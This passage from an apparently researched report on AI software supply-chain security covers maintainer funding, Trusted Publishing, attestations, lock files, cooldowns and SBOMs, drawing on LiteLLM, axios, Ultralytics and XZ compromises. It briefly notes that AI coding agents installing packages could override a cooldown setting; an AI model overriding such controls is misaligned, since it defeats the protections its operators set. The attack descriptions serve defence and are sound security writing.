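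The calculation also covers only stolen credentials. A second active maintainer can publish a fix while the first is away, notice a strange change, or share the work before someone gives up. When attackers were using Saayman's account to delete warnings about axios, another contributor alerted npm. None of the studies here compares how often attackers compromise packages with one maintainer and packages with several. The case against relying on one person is therefore stronger for careless handovers, slow fixes and abandonment than for stolen logins.

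### Paying maintainers

Money can give a maintainer time to answer reports and review changes, though it doesn't make a login harder to steal. Tsakpinis and colleagues examined whether three existing schemes support the packages that matter most. For each package, they multiplied the number of packages that rely on it, counting the package itself, by how far its Maintained score could rise or fall. If 50,000 packages rely on a package with a score of 3, its score could rise by 7 points or fall by 3, giving a possible improvement of 350,000 or a possible decline of 150,000. They then calculated what share of the PyPI total came from the packages in each scheme.

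| Packages supported by | Number | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidelift, which pays maintainers from company subscriptions | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% |
| The ecosyste.ms Python fund | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% |
| GitHub Sponsors, where users choose whom to pay | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% |
| The study's own selection | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% |

The study's selection was bound to score highest because Tsakpinis and colleagues chose it using the same measure. The more interesting result is that the ecosyste.ms fund covers about as much as GitHub Sponsors with a tiny fraction of the packages. Nesbitt, who runs ecosyste.ms, acknowledges that he isn't neutral, but he had no part in the test.

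The improvement column has the same problem as the Maintained score. Its top-ranked packages include `six` and `idna`, where paying someone to make more changes would achieve little. The decline column is more useful because it reflects what users could lose if an active package lost its maintainer.

The study only simulated changes in maintenance, so it doesn't show whether paying people makes packages safer. Earlier research it reviews found that donations don't consistently lead to more development. The amount of development may be the wrong measure, since a finished package mainly needs someone to respond to reported problems.

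Donating can also be difficult. Collin set up a donation account in January 2025, almost ten months after the discovery of the backdoor. Because of a Finnish law on collecting money, he can't accept donations from people in Finland, where he would presumably have many supporters.

### Sharing, forking or replacing a project

Giving every package a second maintainer is unrealistic. In a 2022 comment quoted by Socket, Josh Bressers, a security specialist, counted 28 million npm releases, 16 million of which had one maintainer. He argued that there was no way to find the millions of developers needed to change this. Covering only the most important packages would take far fewer people. Tsakpinis and colleagues' list would need 311 more maintainers, or fewer if some of them helped with several packages.

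Théo Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, studied groups of volunteers who maintain many packages together, so that no package depends on one person who could drop out at any time. However, an attacker who compromises any member with broad publishing rights can tamper with all of the group's packages, so such groups need approval rules even more than a single project does.

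Choosing new maintainers carefully would have helped with both XZ Utils and `event-stream`. Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, makes newcomers read a manual, find a mentor and meet an existing member in person before they get commit access. Someone known only by an email address would have struggled with the in-person meeting. But meeting someone doesn't prove they have good intentions, and few volunteers running a small package alone have time for this process.

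Zimmermann and colleagues suggested training and vetting the most influential maintainers. In their simulation, doing this for about 140 npm maintainers halved the number of unvetted people that an average package relied on. Vetting that many people is manageable, but the simulation assumed that a vetted maintainer is completely safe. Saayman was the sort of prominent maintainer who would have been vetted.

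A maintainer working alone can still add an approval step before publishing. PyPI recommends a GitHub setting that holds each release until someone approves it from a GitHub account. If an attacker gets into the pipeline but not the maintainer's account, the release stays on hold. However, an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's computer can probably approve the release.

If a maintainer has disappeared, other developers can fork the project by copying its code and continuing it under a new name. A fork has maintainers who respond, but existing users don't receive its fixes until they switch. If the old package is a transitive dependency, the developers of the package that requires it usually have to make the switch. Users must also decide whether to trust the fork's maintainers, who may be strangers with no more of a track record than right9ctrl had.

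Linux distributions patch their own copies of a package without waiting for its maintainer. PyPI and npm have no equivalent. Nesbitt adds that most registries' rules for abandoned packages are written for people who want to take over the name permanently, though users may only need one fix. Letting a trusted group publish that fix would be safer than giving control of the package to whoever asks for it.

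Replacing a package is often the cleanest solution when an alternative exists, but it takes work, and the alternative may have only one maintainer too. Miller (2026), in a draft dissertation on how developers deal with abandoned dependencies, notes that even widely used packages end up this way. It therefore makes sense to check for alternatives before a maintainer leaves.

Many of the most heavily used dead packages on npm are tiny, some only about forty lines long. Developers can copy the code of a package this small into their own project. Nobody can then change that copy by publishing a new release, but the developers have to watch for flaws and fix them themselves.

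## Signatures, locked versions and waiting periods

Few AI projects can copy or replace everything they depend on, but they can control which new files they accept and how soon. Publishers can make theft harder by no longer using stored tokens, and can sign a record of where each file came from. Users can lock their projects to exact files and refuse releases that are only hours old.

### Trusted Publishing

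A project that uses Trusted Publishing has no publishing token to steal. With GitHub and PyPI, it works like this:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which GitHub repository and which workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, including the names of the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends the statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the maintainer's settings.
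4. If they match, PyPI issues a credential that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow uses the credential to upload the new version.

PyPI recommends this because a thief can steal a stored token unnoticed and use it long afterwards. LiteLLM and Telnyx both had stored tokens stolen in March 2026 and have since switched.

Trusted Publishing alone might not have protected LiteLLM in March. The hijacked scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step, so with Trusted Publishing it might have been able to request a short-lived credential and use it immediately. Projects also have to keep scans and tests separate from the publishing job, as LiteLLM did afterwards.

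Mozilla.ai publishes any-llm, its alternative to LiteLLM, only through GitHub workflows, and none of its maintainers has a PyPI token. But under Trusted Publishing, anyone who can change and run the release workflow can publish the package. The October attacker, who had no PyPI token, used stolen GitHub tokens to change what LiteLLM's pipeline built and then to start it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* therefore overstates the protection when it concludes that nobody can use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious version.

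The same goes for axios. On the day of the attack, Willison noted that the project had an open proposal to adopt Trusted Publishing, which would have let only its GitHub workflows publish to npm. But the attackers were already using Jason Saayman's GitHub account to delete warnings, so they could probably have run the workflow too, though this would have left more traces.

Projects can also lose much of the benefit of Trusted Publishing by keeping an old token, as Ultralytics did. PyPI still allows tokens because the only build services that support Trusted Publishing are GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI planned to look for unused tokens in projects that release through Trusted Publishing, since those projects probably no longer need them. A maintainer can prevent the problem by revoking every old token on the day of the switch.

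The investigation also found a setting that maintainers easily miss. They can add an approval step on GitHub without configuring PyPI to require it, and PyPI did not warn them about the omission. A workflow that skipped the approval could then still publish. The missing setting made no difference to the Ultralytics attack.

### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

Trusted Publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right repository. Until October 2026, npm identified repositories by name and ignored the permanent ID number that GitHub gives each one, according to Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*.

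If a developer renames or deletes a GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address. A workflow there could then pass for the trusted one without the attacker having to steal anything.

Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report.

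The 1,500 exposed packages had ten million downloads in total, or about 6,700 each on average. Axios alone has over 100 million a week, so most of the exposed packages must have been obscure. Bloom says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of them, but an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious.

### What an attestation proves

A user who downloads a package normally has no proof that it came from the project's public source code. An attestation links the two. For an early version of his own package `llm`, Willison shows that the attestation and its entry in a public log record:

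- a hash of the package file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents
- the repository and the workflow that published it
- the event that started the workflow, in this case a new release on GitHub
- the exact version of the repository that the workflow ran from

To check a download, a user computes its hash, compares it with the one in the attestation and verifies the signature. The user also has to know which repository to expect, because an attestation from a stranger's repository can be valid.

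PyPI began accepting attestations in late 2024. Projects that use Trusted Publishing through the standard GitHub publishing step produce them automatically, and about 20,000 packages could do so from the start.

The Ultralytics attack a few weeks later gave investigators an early chance to use attestations. The first pair of malicious releases had attestations from the project's normal workflow. PyPI could therefore tell that the attacker had not uploaded them with a stolen token, and that the malicious code must have been in the source repository or entered during the build. Investigators eventually traced it to the build cache. The second pair, uploaded with an old token, had no attestations.

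By then people had already installed the malicious releases. PyPI hoped that installation tools would one day record where each package normally comes from and flag any release that lacks the usual proof of origin. This check would have caught the second pair of Ultralytics releases but not the first pair, which came from the expected source.

### Malicious releases with valid signatures

LiteLLM's October release would have passed too. The attacker had redirected the release workflow to a repository under `Berri-AI`, a near-copy of the company's real account name, `BerriAI`. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built and signed the code there. The signature and origin therefore looked correct, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. An attestation identifies the workflow that ran, and that workflow belonged to LiteLLM.

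A simpler warning sign also failed. After the attacks in March, Willison suggested treating a new version as suspicious if it had no matching GitHub release. In October, version 1.107.0 had an official source tag on GitHub, and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* notes that the tagged source contained none of the malicious files.

Comparing the package with the source did expose the tampering. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's public code. Except for five edited files, the archive matched a commit from about two hours after the one the tag pointed to. Four of the edits also appear in LiteLLM's clean releases. The fifth added one line to the build settings, which put the malicious files in the finished package.

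An automatic comparison of each release with the public source would have had trouble here, because LiteLLM's legitimate releases also differ a little from that source. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged the clean versions too. LiteLLM could make this kind of check far more useful by building each release from exactly the code its tag points to.

In August 2026, a worm spread with valid signatures. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised npm release that ran on install, stole cloud credentials and could republish itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. The release carried valid provenance, npm's signed record of the pipeline that published it. A worm that gets into a release pipeline can publish as that pipeline, and the provenance will correctly name the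 pipeline.

One remedy is for someone else to repeat the build. Google's OSS Rebuild project works out how to build a popular package from its public source, builds it and compares the result with the file on the registry, ignoring harmless differences such as compression. If the two match, it publishes an attestation of its own. By Willison's count, it covered about 5,000 PyPI packages in July 2025.

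A rebuild of Ultralytics 8.3.41 from the public source would not have contained the cryptocurrency miner, and a rebuild of LiteLLM 1.107.0 would not have contained the credential-stealing files. But rebuilding only protects users whose installers wait for the result, and it can't help when an attacker has put malicious code in the public source.

### How a lock file works

Lock files don't depend on the publisher's security at all. The developer chooses a set of files once, and the installer accepts only those files until the developer changes the list:

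1. The developer runs a tool such as `uv lock`, `pipenv` or `pip-compile` with its hash option. It picks a version of every package the project needs, including the transitive ones.
2. The tool writes each version into the lock file, along with the hashes of its files.
3. On later installs, the installer fetches exactly those versions and doesn't look for newer ones.
4. It computes the hash of each file it downloads. If the hash isn't in the lock file, the installation stops.

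Lock files get long because they list every dependency. When Willison tried pip's new `pip lock` command on two of his own tools, it produced 519 lines.

Many Python developers instead use `pip freeze`, which lists the installed packages and their version numbers. PyPI warns that this list is not a lock file because it contains no hashes. An entry such as `litellm==1.82.6` identifies a release, which can consist of several files. LiteLLM 1.107.0 had seven wheels for different operating systems and processors.

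The missing hashes mattered most while PyPI still let publishers add files to old releases. pip installs a wheel instead of source code when a release has both, so an attacker could have added a wheel to an old release that had none, and the next person to install that version would have got the attacker's file.

### PyPI's 14-day limit

PyPI's rule against adding files to releases more than 14 days old now blocks most of this attack. PyPI had left releases open because a release often has several files, and publishers upload them one at a time. According to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers, PyPI had no way to tell when a publisher had finished. Some projects also added files to old releases to support new versions of Python.

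Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that developers at a packaging summit were willing to give this up and publish a new version number instead. Seth Larson's change went into PyPI's code on July 8, 2026. It stopped at least one maintainer from rehearsing releases every night on PyPI's test registry under the same version number. Someone in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* argued for accepting such drawbacks because PyPI could always relax the rule later but could not undo an attack.

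Developers still need hashes because an attacker can add a file to a release during its first 14 days. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) also tells users not to rely on the limit yet. Python has no agreed definition of a closed release, and installers can't check with PyPI whether a release is closed. PEP 694, a proposed standard for uploads, is meant to solve both problems.

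### When a locked project is still exposed

Every project eventually has to update its lock file. If a developer updates it while a malicious release is available, the package manager records the malicious file's hash, and every later install accepts that file as correct. Automated update services make this more likely because they can propose a new version soon after it appears.

A lock file also covers only the software installed from it. Callum McMahon's project had an old, harmless version of LiteLLM, but a plugin in his code editor fetched the malicious one separately. Workflow steps and Docker images need locks of their own. PyPI advises projects to refer to a workflow step by its commit hash instead of a movable version label. Cornelißen likewise recommends requesting a Docker image by its digest, which is a hash of its contents, instead of a general tag such as `latest`. In October,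 that tag delivered LiteLLM's malicious image even to people who had locked their own Python packages.

Lock files do little to protect people who install a library. The library's developers may have one for their own testing, but pip ignores it and follows the library's looser version rules. PyPI therefore aims its advice to use lock files at people who build applications.

### Cooldowns

A cooldown applies when a project updates to a new version. With a three-day cooldown, an installer that runs at noon on Friday ignores everything published since noon on Tuesday and picks the newest version from before then.

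Willison tested a waiting period in April 2026 with his package `llm`. He had published version 0.31 three days earlier, and when he set pip to accept only versions at least four days old, it installed 0.30.

Most of the main package tools added cooldowns within a few months of each other:

| Tool | Language | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | 10.16 | September 2025 |
| Yarn | JavaScript | 4.10.0 | September 2025 |
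| Bun | JavaScript | 1.3 | October 2025 |
| Deno | JavaScript | 2.6 | December 2025 |
| uv | Python | 0.9.17 | December 2025 |
| pip, fixed dates only | Python | 26.0 | January 2026 |
| npm | JavaScript | 11.10.0 | February 2026 |
| pip, number of days | Python | 26.1 | April 2026 |

The uv entry is for waiting periods measured in days, since uv could already exclude everything after a fixed date. A fixed date is awkward for everyday use because somebody has to keep moving it forward. Larson suggested a scheduled job to rewrite pip's settings file, but pip 26.1 made that job unnecessary. Pip 26.1 doesn't run on Python 3.9, which Apple still supplied with macOS in April, so Mac users may have to install a newer Python first.

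Developers have to turn on the cooldown in pip and uv, which takes one line in a settings file. For a three-day cooldown, the line is `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` for pip or `exclude-newer = "P3D"` for uv. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole computer so that it applies to every install.

That is particularly useful on computers where AI agents install software. Adebayo reports Bloom's finding that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, so nobody is likely to check each one's age by hand. But an agent that can run any command can also override the setting, so a company that wants to enforce a cooldown needs to do it somewhere the agent can't change it.

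Since the summer of 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's update service, has held back ordinary updates for three days by default. GitHub's reasoning, as quoted by Slashdot, is that most of these attacks last less than three days and that a longer wait would hold projects back for little benefit.

### Testing a three-day cooldown on six attacks

A cooldown blocks a malicious release if somebody removes that release before the waiting period ends. The table applies a three-day cooldown to six attacks, assuming that users had it switched on.

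| Attack | Time available | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | 12 h 24 min | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | about 5 days | Only for installs in the first three days |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, February 2024 | 34 days | No |

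PyPI measured the windows for Telnyx and LiteLLM in March. Telnyx reported a longer window of 6 hours 22 minutes, which leads to the same conclusion. The torchtriton figure runs from December 25, the earliest install date in PyTorch's warning, to the day PyTorch discovered the package. The XZ figure runs from the release to Andres Freund's public warning.

Even a one-day cooldown would have blocked the LiteLLM, Telnyx and Ultralytics releases in the table. It would have prevented all 119,000-plus downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March. The extra two days are a safety margin for attacks that start on a weekend or nobody notices at first.

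The malicious torchtriton package was available for less than a one-week cooldown would have lasted, but the people at risk were installing PyTorch's nightly builds. To get each new build right away, they would have had to exempt PyTorch from the cooldown, and many would probably have exempted its dependencies too.

A cooldown of a few days could not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor or the `event-stream` attack, in which the malicious dependency stayed available for weeks. Stable Linux distributions escaped the XZ backdoor because they take months to adopt new versions, in effect a very long cooldown. That delay is workable for a compression tool, but few AI developers would wait months for a package that connects them to the latest models.

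A cooldown in pip has no effect on Docker images. In October, LiteLLM's malicious images also stayed up longer than the PyPI package, by almost half an hour on GitHub's container registry and almost an hour on Docker Hub.

The times in the table may also be misleadingly short, because they come from attacks that people noticed. The March attack was noticed partly because a bug in the malware crashed a laptop. Attackers who expect their victims to wait three days can write a payload that does nothing for the first four days. The malicious `mistralai` release shows how easily they could do this, since its payload came from a server that at first sent only harmless text. Researchers who read the code can still spot a program that downloads and runs other programs, but users would have no strange behaviour to report.

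William Woodruff popularised the term "dependency cooldowns" in November 2025. As Willison relays it, Woodruff argues that cooldowns stop most of the large, visible attacks and cost almost nothing to set up. He doesn't claim that they stop every attacker. The table supports the claim about large attacks, but the drawbacks of a cooldown depend on what else it delays.

### The cost of late repairs

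A cooldown delays security fixes as well as malware. If a new release fixes a flaw that attackers can already exploit, a three-day cooldown leaves users exposed for three more days.

The update services Dependabot and Renovate ignore the cooldown by default when an update fixes a known security flaw. pip and uv have no such exception in the basic setting, but a developer can set the cooldown to zero for a single install. Willison advises keeping the cooldown and watching for security advisories, the notices in which projects announce their security flaws.

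Exempting security fixes from the waiting period works only if the advisory is published by the time attacks begin. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when it releases a fix, even if it hasn't published an advisory, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix. An update service that waits for the advisory would treat the fix as an ordinary update and hold it back for three days, while attackers could already exploit the flaw.

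Projects can close part of that gap by publishing the fix and the advisory together. LiteLLM also tried giving customers the fix before attackers could see it. On October 6, 2026, it finished repairing a critical flaw that affected only servers with an enterprise licence. An attacker who could reach such a server over the network could become its administrator without logging in, and on some servers could then run any code. The same day, LiteLLM put the repaired versions in a new private registry and tried to notify every enterprise customer. It released the fix publicly on October 27.

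LiteLLM calls the trial a success, but it took up most of the release team's time for three weeks, because engineers had to build, test and publish every release twice, once for the public and once for the private registry. Getting customers to install the fix was even harder. Some didn't know about it or hadn't applied it, so LiteLLM kept the flaw secret a week longer than planned.

The trial also overlapped with the October attack. LiteLLM was releasing an unusual number of fixes for older versions at the time, and Wang says this is why the company had relaxed its approval rule that week. After the attack, LiteLLM told public users to stay on version 1.106.2 or another version from before the incident. The public fix for that series came in 1.106.5, on October 27. An enterprise customer who used the public packages and followed that advice therefore avoided the malware but remained exposed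 to the critical flaw for six days.

LiteLLM plans to send fixes for the most severe problems found in the Trail of Bits review first to the permanent registry that replaced the trial one. Enterprise customers are easy to identify, but LiteLLM is still considering how to include users of the free version. That will be much harder because an attacker can also sign up as a free user.

The risk of delaying a security fix depends on the machine. A LiteLLM gateway open to the internet needs security fixes within hours. A developer's laptop or a build server usually accepts no connections from strangers, so an outsider would struggle to exploit most flaws in its packages, but malicious code in a compromised release runs there without the attacker having to connect. A company can reasonably keep the cooldown on everywhere and make someone responsible for manually pushing urgent fixes to the exposed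 servers.

Exceptions to the waiting period are risky because an attacker who controls a project can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix, and people in a hurry may skip the wait. Checking that the advisory comes from a source other than the account that published the release, before making an exception, helps guard against this.

### Who looks at new releases first

Willison describes cooldowns as waiting in the hope that an attack will be "spotted by someone else". If everyone waits, there may be nobody left to spot it, and the malicious release will do its damage three days later.

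The March attack is some evidence for this. McMahon found the malware because it had crashed his laptop, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. If he and those users had all been using a cooldown, the malware would have been discovered only if someone had examined the package on purpose.

However, PyPI works with outside researchers who regularly scan packages and can report malware through a faster channel. In October, researchers at Upwind, a security company, made the first report about LiteLLM, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. Researchers can start scanning a file as soon as it reaches the registry, without waiting for it to harm someone, and a cooldown gives them three days to finish.

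It's also unlikely that everyone will wait. During the March attack, people downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute. If a cooldown had blocked nine out of ten of those downloads, 78 a minute would have remained, or about 6,000 in the 79 minutes between the upload and the first report to PyPI. There would still have been plenty of machines on which something could visibly go wrong.

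The objection is about fairness, because people who haven't heard of cooldowns would be testing new releases for everyone else and risking their own passwords. Companies that can afford it could do some of that testing by installing new releases immediately on isolated machines that hold no real credentials, and reporting anything odd to the registry.

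## Keeping an inventory of AI dependencies

When a registry announces a compromised release, an organisation has to find out whether any of its machines installed it. Many first check a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An SBOM describes one version of the software at one moment, so its usefulness depends on how it was made and whether anyone kept older copies.

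### Reading one entry

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other agencies agreed on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) defines 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself and eight describe each component. The table shows the eight component fields for LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last clean version before the March attack, with the matching field names in the two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX.

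| Field | Sample value | CycloneDX | SPDX 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | BerriAI | `supplier` | `supplier` |
| Name | litellm | `name` | `name` |
| Version | 1.82.6 | `version` | `versionInfo` |
| Identifier | `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6` | `purl` | `externalRefs` |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | `alg` | `algorithm` |
| Hash value | 164a3ef3e19f309e… | `content` | `checksumValue` |
| Licence | MIT | `licenses` | `licenseDeclared` |
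| Dependency relationship | DSPy needs litellm | `dependencies` | `relationships` |

The producer is whoever developed the component, and is the contact for security problems. If nobody can tell who that is, the entry should list the component's origin as unknown. The name and version are for human readers. Software relies more on the identifier, which includes the registry, because an unrelated package on npm could have the same name.

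The hash identifies one exact file and comes from the list of releases that LiteLLM checked after the March attack. The licence matters mainly to lawyers. The dependency relationship shows why LiteLLM is present, which helps a developer who installed DSPy and has never heard of LiteLLM.

None of these fields shows whether a release is safe. An entry for the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 would give the correct producer, BerriAI, and the correct file hash. The entry becomes useful once someone matches it against a warning about that version.

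Among the nine fields about the SBOM itself, the timestamp and the "generation context" matter most after an attack. The generation context records whether the SBOM was made before, during or after the build. The generation context and the hash are among ten fields that the 2021 edition of the guidance lacked.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, where it began as a way to track licences. Both are now international standards, and an organisation can use either to check whether its software includes a particular version of LiteLLM.

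CycloneDX and SPDX differ more in how they describe relationships. CycloneDX lists components and, separately, which component depends on which. SPDX can also link a package to individual files, or a finished file to the source it came from, which makes it more expressive and harder to read.

The CycloneDX and SPDX formats have both added fields for AI. Since version 1.5, CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models, with room for a model card, which summarises how developers trained the model and where it performs badly. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal on GitHub for checking AI inventories, lists training datasets as separate components of the type "data". SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets. These cover details such as a model's settings and limitations, how a dataset was collected, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. An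 SPDX file can also record which dataset a model was trained on. But version 3.0 changed the structure of the format, so a tool written for SPDX 2.3 can't read 3.0 files without an update.

### Four places to get the list

A tool can build an inventory from several sources. Suppose a project declares one requirement, `dspy`, and its developers package the finished application as a container.

| Source | What it shows for this project | What it misses |
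|---|---|---|
| Declared requirements | One package, with no version | Every transitive dependency, including LiteLLM |
| Lock file | About 72 packages with exact versions and hashes | Anything that people install without using the lock file |
| Installed environment | The versions on that machine now | Earlier versions, other environments on the same machine and, usually, hashes of the original files |
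| Finished container | Python packages plus the operating system's own | Build tools that developers left out of the image, and anything the program downloads after it starts |

A lock file records the packages the developers meant to install, while a scan of the environment lists the packages that are installed. The two can differ if somebody ran pip by hand. Comparing them is an easy way to find such changes.

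The scan of the environment usually has no hash for the package because pip unpacks the file it downloads without recording its hash. A scanner can still read the package's name and version from the metadata pip leaves behind. If someone has deleted that metadata to shrink a container, the package may still run, but a simple scanner won't list it.

Even a perfect inventory of the finished product would not have listed Trivy, the hijacked scanner at the start of the March attack, because Trivy ran in LiteLLM's release pipeline and was not part of LiteLLM. Organisations need a separate inventory of their build tools and workflow steps, since these can have access to publishing credentials.

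Copied code is also easy to lose track of, because the original package's name no longer appears in the dependency list. CISA recommends listing copied code as if it were a dependency, so that it can be found when a flaw is discovered.

### How far SBOM tools disagree

In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues ran four SBOM generators (Trivy, Syft, Microsoft's SBOM tool and GitHub's dependency graph) on 7,876 open-source projects. All four left out dependencies, and they produced different lists for the same projects.

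A loose version rule is enough to cause this. Given `litellm>=1.80`, a tool has at least four options:

- It can skip the entry because there is no exact version.
- It can list LiteLLM with the version unknown.
- It can list version 1.80, the lowest that the rule allows.
- It can look up the newest version that the rule allows and list that.

The last option gives a result that changes with the date. At noon UTC on October 21, 2026, the newest version was the malicious 1.107.0. A day later it was 1.106.2, so a tool that looked up the newest version then would have produced a reassuring entry for a machine that had installed the malware.

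Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, built an SBOM generator that works out dependencies much as pip does. Compared with the best existing tools, it raised average precision (the share of listed components that are really there) and recall (the share of real components that are listed) by 60%, and cut false positives to a tenth. Researchers tend to test their own tools under conditions that suit them, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a gap that large means the existing tools were often wrong about Python projects.

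Around 40% of the LLM repositories in Liu and colleagues' sample had no dependency file, so an inventory generator that relied on declared requirements would have produced an empty list for them.

CISA's minimum elements for SBOMs don't cover accuracy or completeness, though CISA suggests checking SBOMs against source repositories or with tools that analyse finished programs. A signature on an SBOM proves who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the list may still be incomplete.

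### Where AI dependencies escape the inventory

Most inventories cover software that an organisation builds and releases. Much AI work happens elsewhere:

- **Notebooks.** A notebook combines code, text and results in one document, and any of its cells can install a package. Hosted notebooks often run on a temporary machine that disappears, along with its packages, at the end of the session.
- **Developers' laptops.** A scan of Callum McMahon's own project would have found only its harmless copy of LiteLLM, and not the malicious one that his editor plugin fetched. CISA asks for each copy to have its own entry, but the tool has to look in the right place first.
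- **Container tags.** An entry such as `litellm:main-stable` doesn't show which image ran, so an inventory needs the image's digest.
- **Code that comes with a model.** Some model repositories include Python files that run when a program loads the model, and those files may need further packages. CISA lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code. A tool that treats all model weights as data would therefore drop them, even though some weight formats can carry code.
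- **Tools that coding agents install.** Bloom Security's figure of up to 350 packages a month on a developer's computer is far too many to record by hand. An agent may also work in a temporary environment and delete it when the task is done.

It is more practical for an organisation to make every machine download packages through a registry it runs, and to keep that registry's logs, than to ask people to fill in a form for each installation. Forms won't close these gaps, because the person often doesn't know that an installation has happened.

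### Did we run LiteLLM 1.107.0 on October 21?

To answer this question, an organisation first needs the exposure windows. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, puts the PyPI window at 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images were available from 11:46 to 14:20 under the tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The closing times match those in Wang's account.

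Suppose the organisation used LiteLLM in four places and takes a fresh inventory on October 22. Version 1.107.0 appears in the older records but not in the new inventory.

| Use of LiteLLM | Inventory on October 22 | Dated record from October 21 | Did it run 1.107.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application that installs only from a lock file | 1.106.2 | The lock file's history shows 1.106.2 all day | No |
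| Test job that accepts any version from 1.80 | 1.106.2 | The log of a job at 11:58 shows pip installing 1.107.0 | Yes |
| Gateway that uses the `main-stable` image and restarted at 13:40 | A clean image | The server's log contains the digest of the malicious image | Yes |
| Notebook on a temporary machine | Nothing | None | Unknown |

The test job is the easiest to overlook because its machine existed for only a few minutes, so there is nothing left to scan. But the malware ran whenever Python started, so it could have stolen any credentials on that machine.

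A missing record doesn't show that the notebook is safe. The organisation can narrow the possibilities by asking its owner when they last started it, but may never know for certain whether it was affected.

LiteLLM's notice about the March attack gives a command, `pip show litellm`, that prints the version currently installed on a machine. It also includes user-contributed scripts that search the logs of past automated jobs for LiteLLM next to a malicious version number.

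Anyone reusing the scripts for October would have to change the dates and the version number, and should know about three weaknesses:

1. They select jobs by starting time. A job that started at 11:20 could have installed LiteLLM at 11:45, so the search has to begin well before the exposure window.
2. They skip a job if its log is missing or access is denied. The final report can therefore read "No matches found" when the scripts had no logs to search.
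3. They expect a single hyphen or equals sign between the name and the version. That matches pip's usual output, `litellm-1.82.8`, but not `litellm==1.82.8`, which is how the installer uv reports the same thing.

The third weakness is serious because many AI projects use uv, but changing one character fixes it. The second is harder to fix because expired logs can't be searched. GitHub keeps workflow logs for 90 days by default, so those from March 24 expired around June 22. Markovic reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A company that first learned of its exposure then would have needed its own copies of the logs. The logs from October 21 will expire around January 19, 2027.

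Logs from an internal registry are probably the best single record, since they can show which machine requested which file and when. They work only if machines can't download packages directly from PyPI. They also miss installs that reused a copy from a machine's own cache.

Saved SBOMs help with software that the organisation released. CISA recommends creating a new one for every build, including builds that only update a dependency. If the organisation keeps them all, it can search October's SBOMs in seconds. If each new SBOM overwrites the last, only the latest remains, and the organisation has the same problem as with a fresh scan. A complete archive would still omit the test job, because that job never released anything.

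### Why the mistralai question was easier

After attackers compromised the `mistralai` package in May, LiteLLM had a much simpler question to answer, because its software never uses that package.

A search of LiteLLM's source code and dependency list can support the claim that no version of LiteLLM ever used the package. No logs are needed, because the claim doesn't depend on what anyone installed at a particular hour. The question about 1.107.0 concerns a package that an organisation does use, so the answer depends on which version the organisation had during a window of less than three hours.

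LiteLLM also stated that the compromised package never runs in any LiteLLM environment. A source search can't prove this for every employee's laptop, since someone might have installed `mistralai` for another project. LiteLLM acknowledged that its users might have installed it too, and told anyone with the malicious version in the same environment to follow Mistral's guidance.

An organisation can use an SBOM in the same way to confirm that it has never used a package, provided that the SBOM includes transitive dependencies. Many DSPy users had LiteLLM only as a transitive dependency, so a list of direct dependencies would have missed it.

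### What the rules require

Only one of the three main documents is law.

| Document | Date | Binding? | Software dependencies to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM duty applies from December 11, 2027 | Yes | At least the top level |
| CISA's minimum elements | July 29, 2026 | No | All, including transitive ones |
| G7 minimum elements for AI | May 12, 2026 | No | All |

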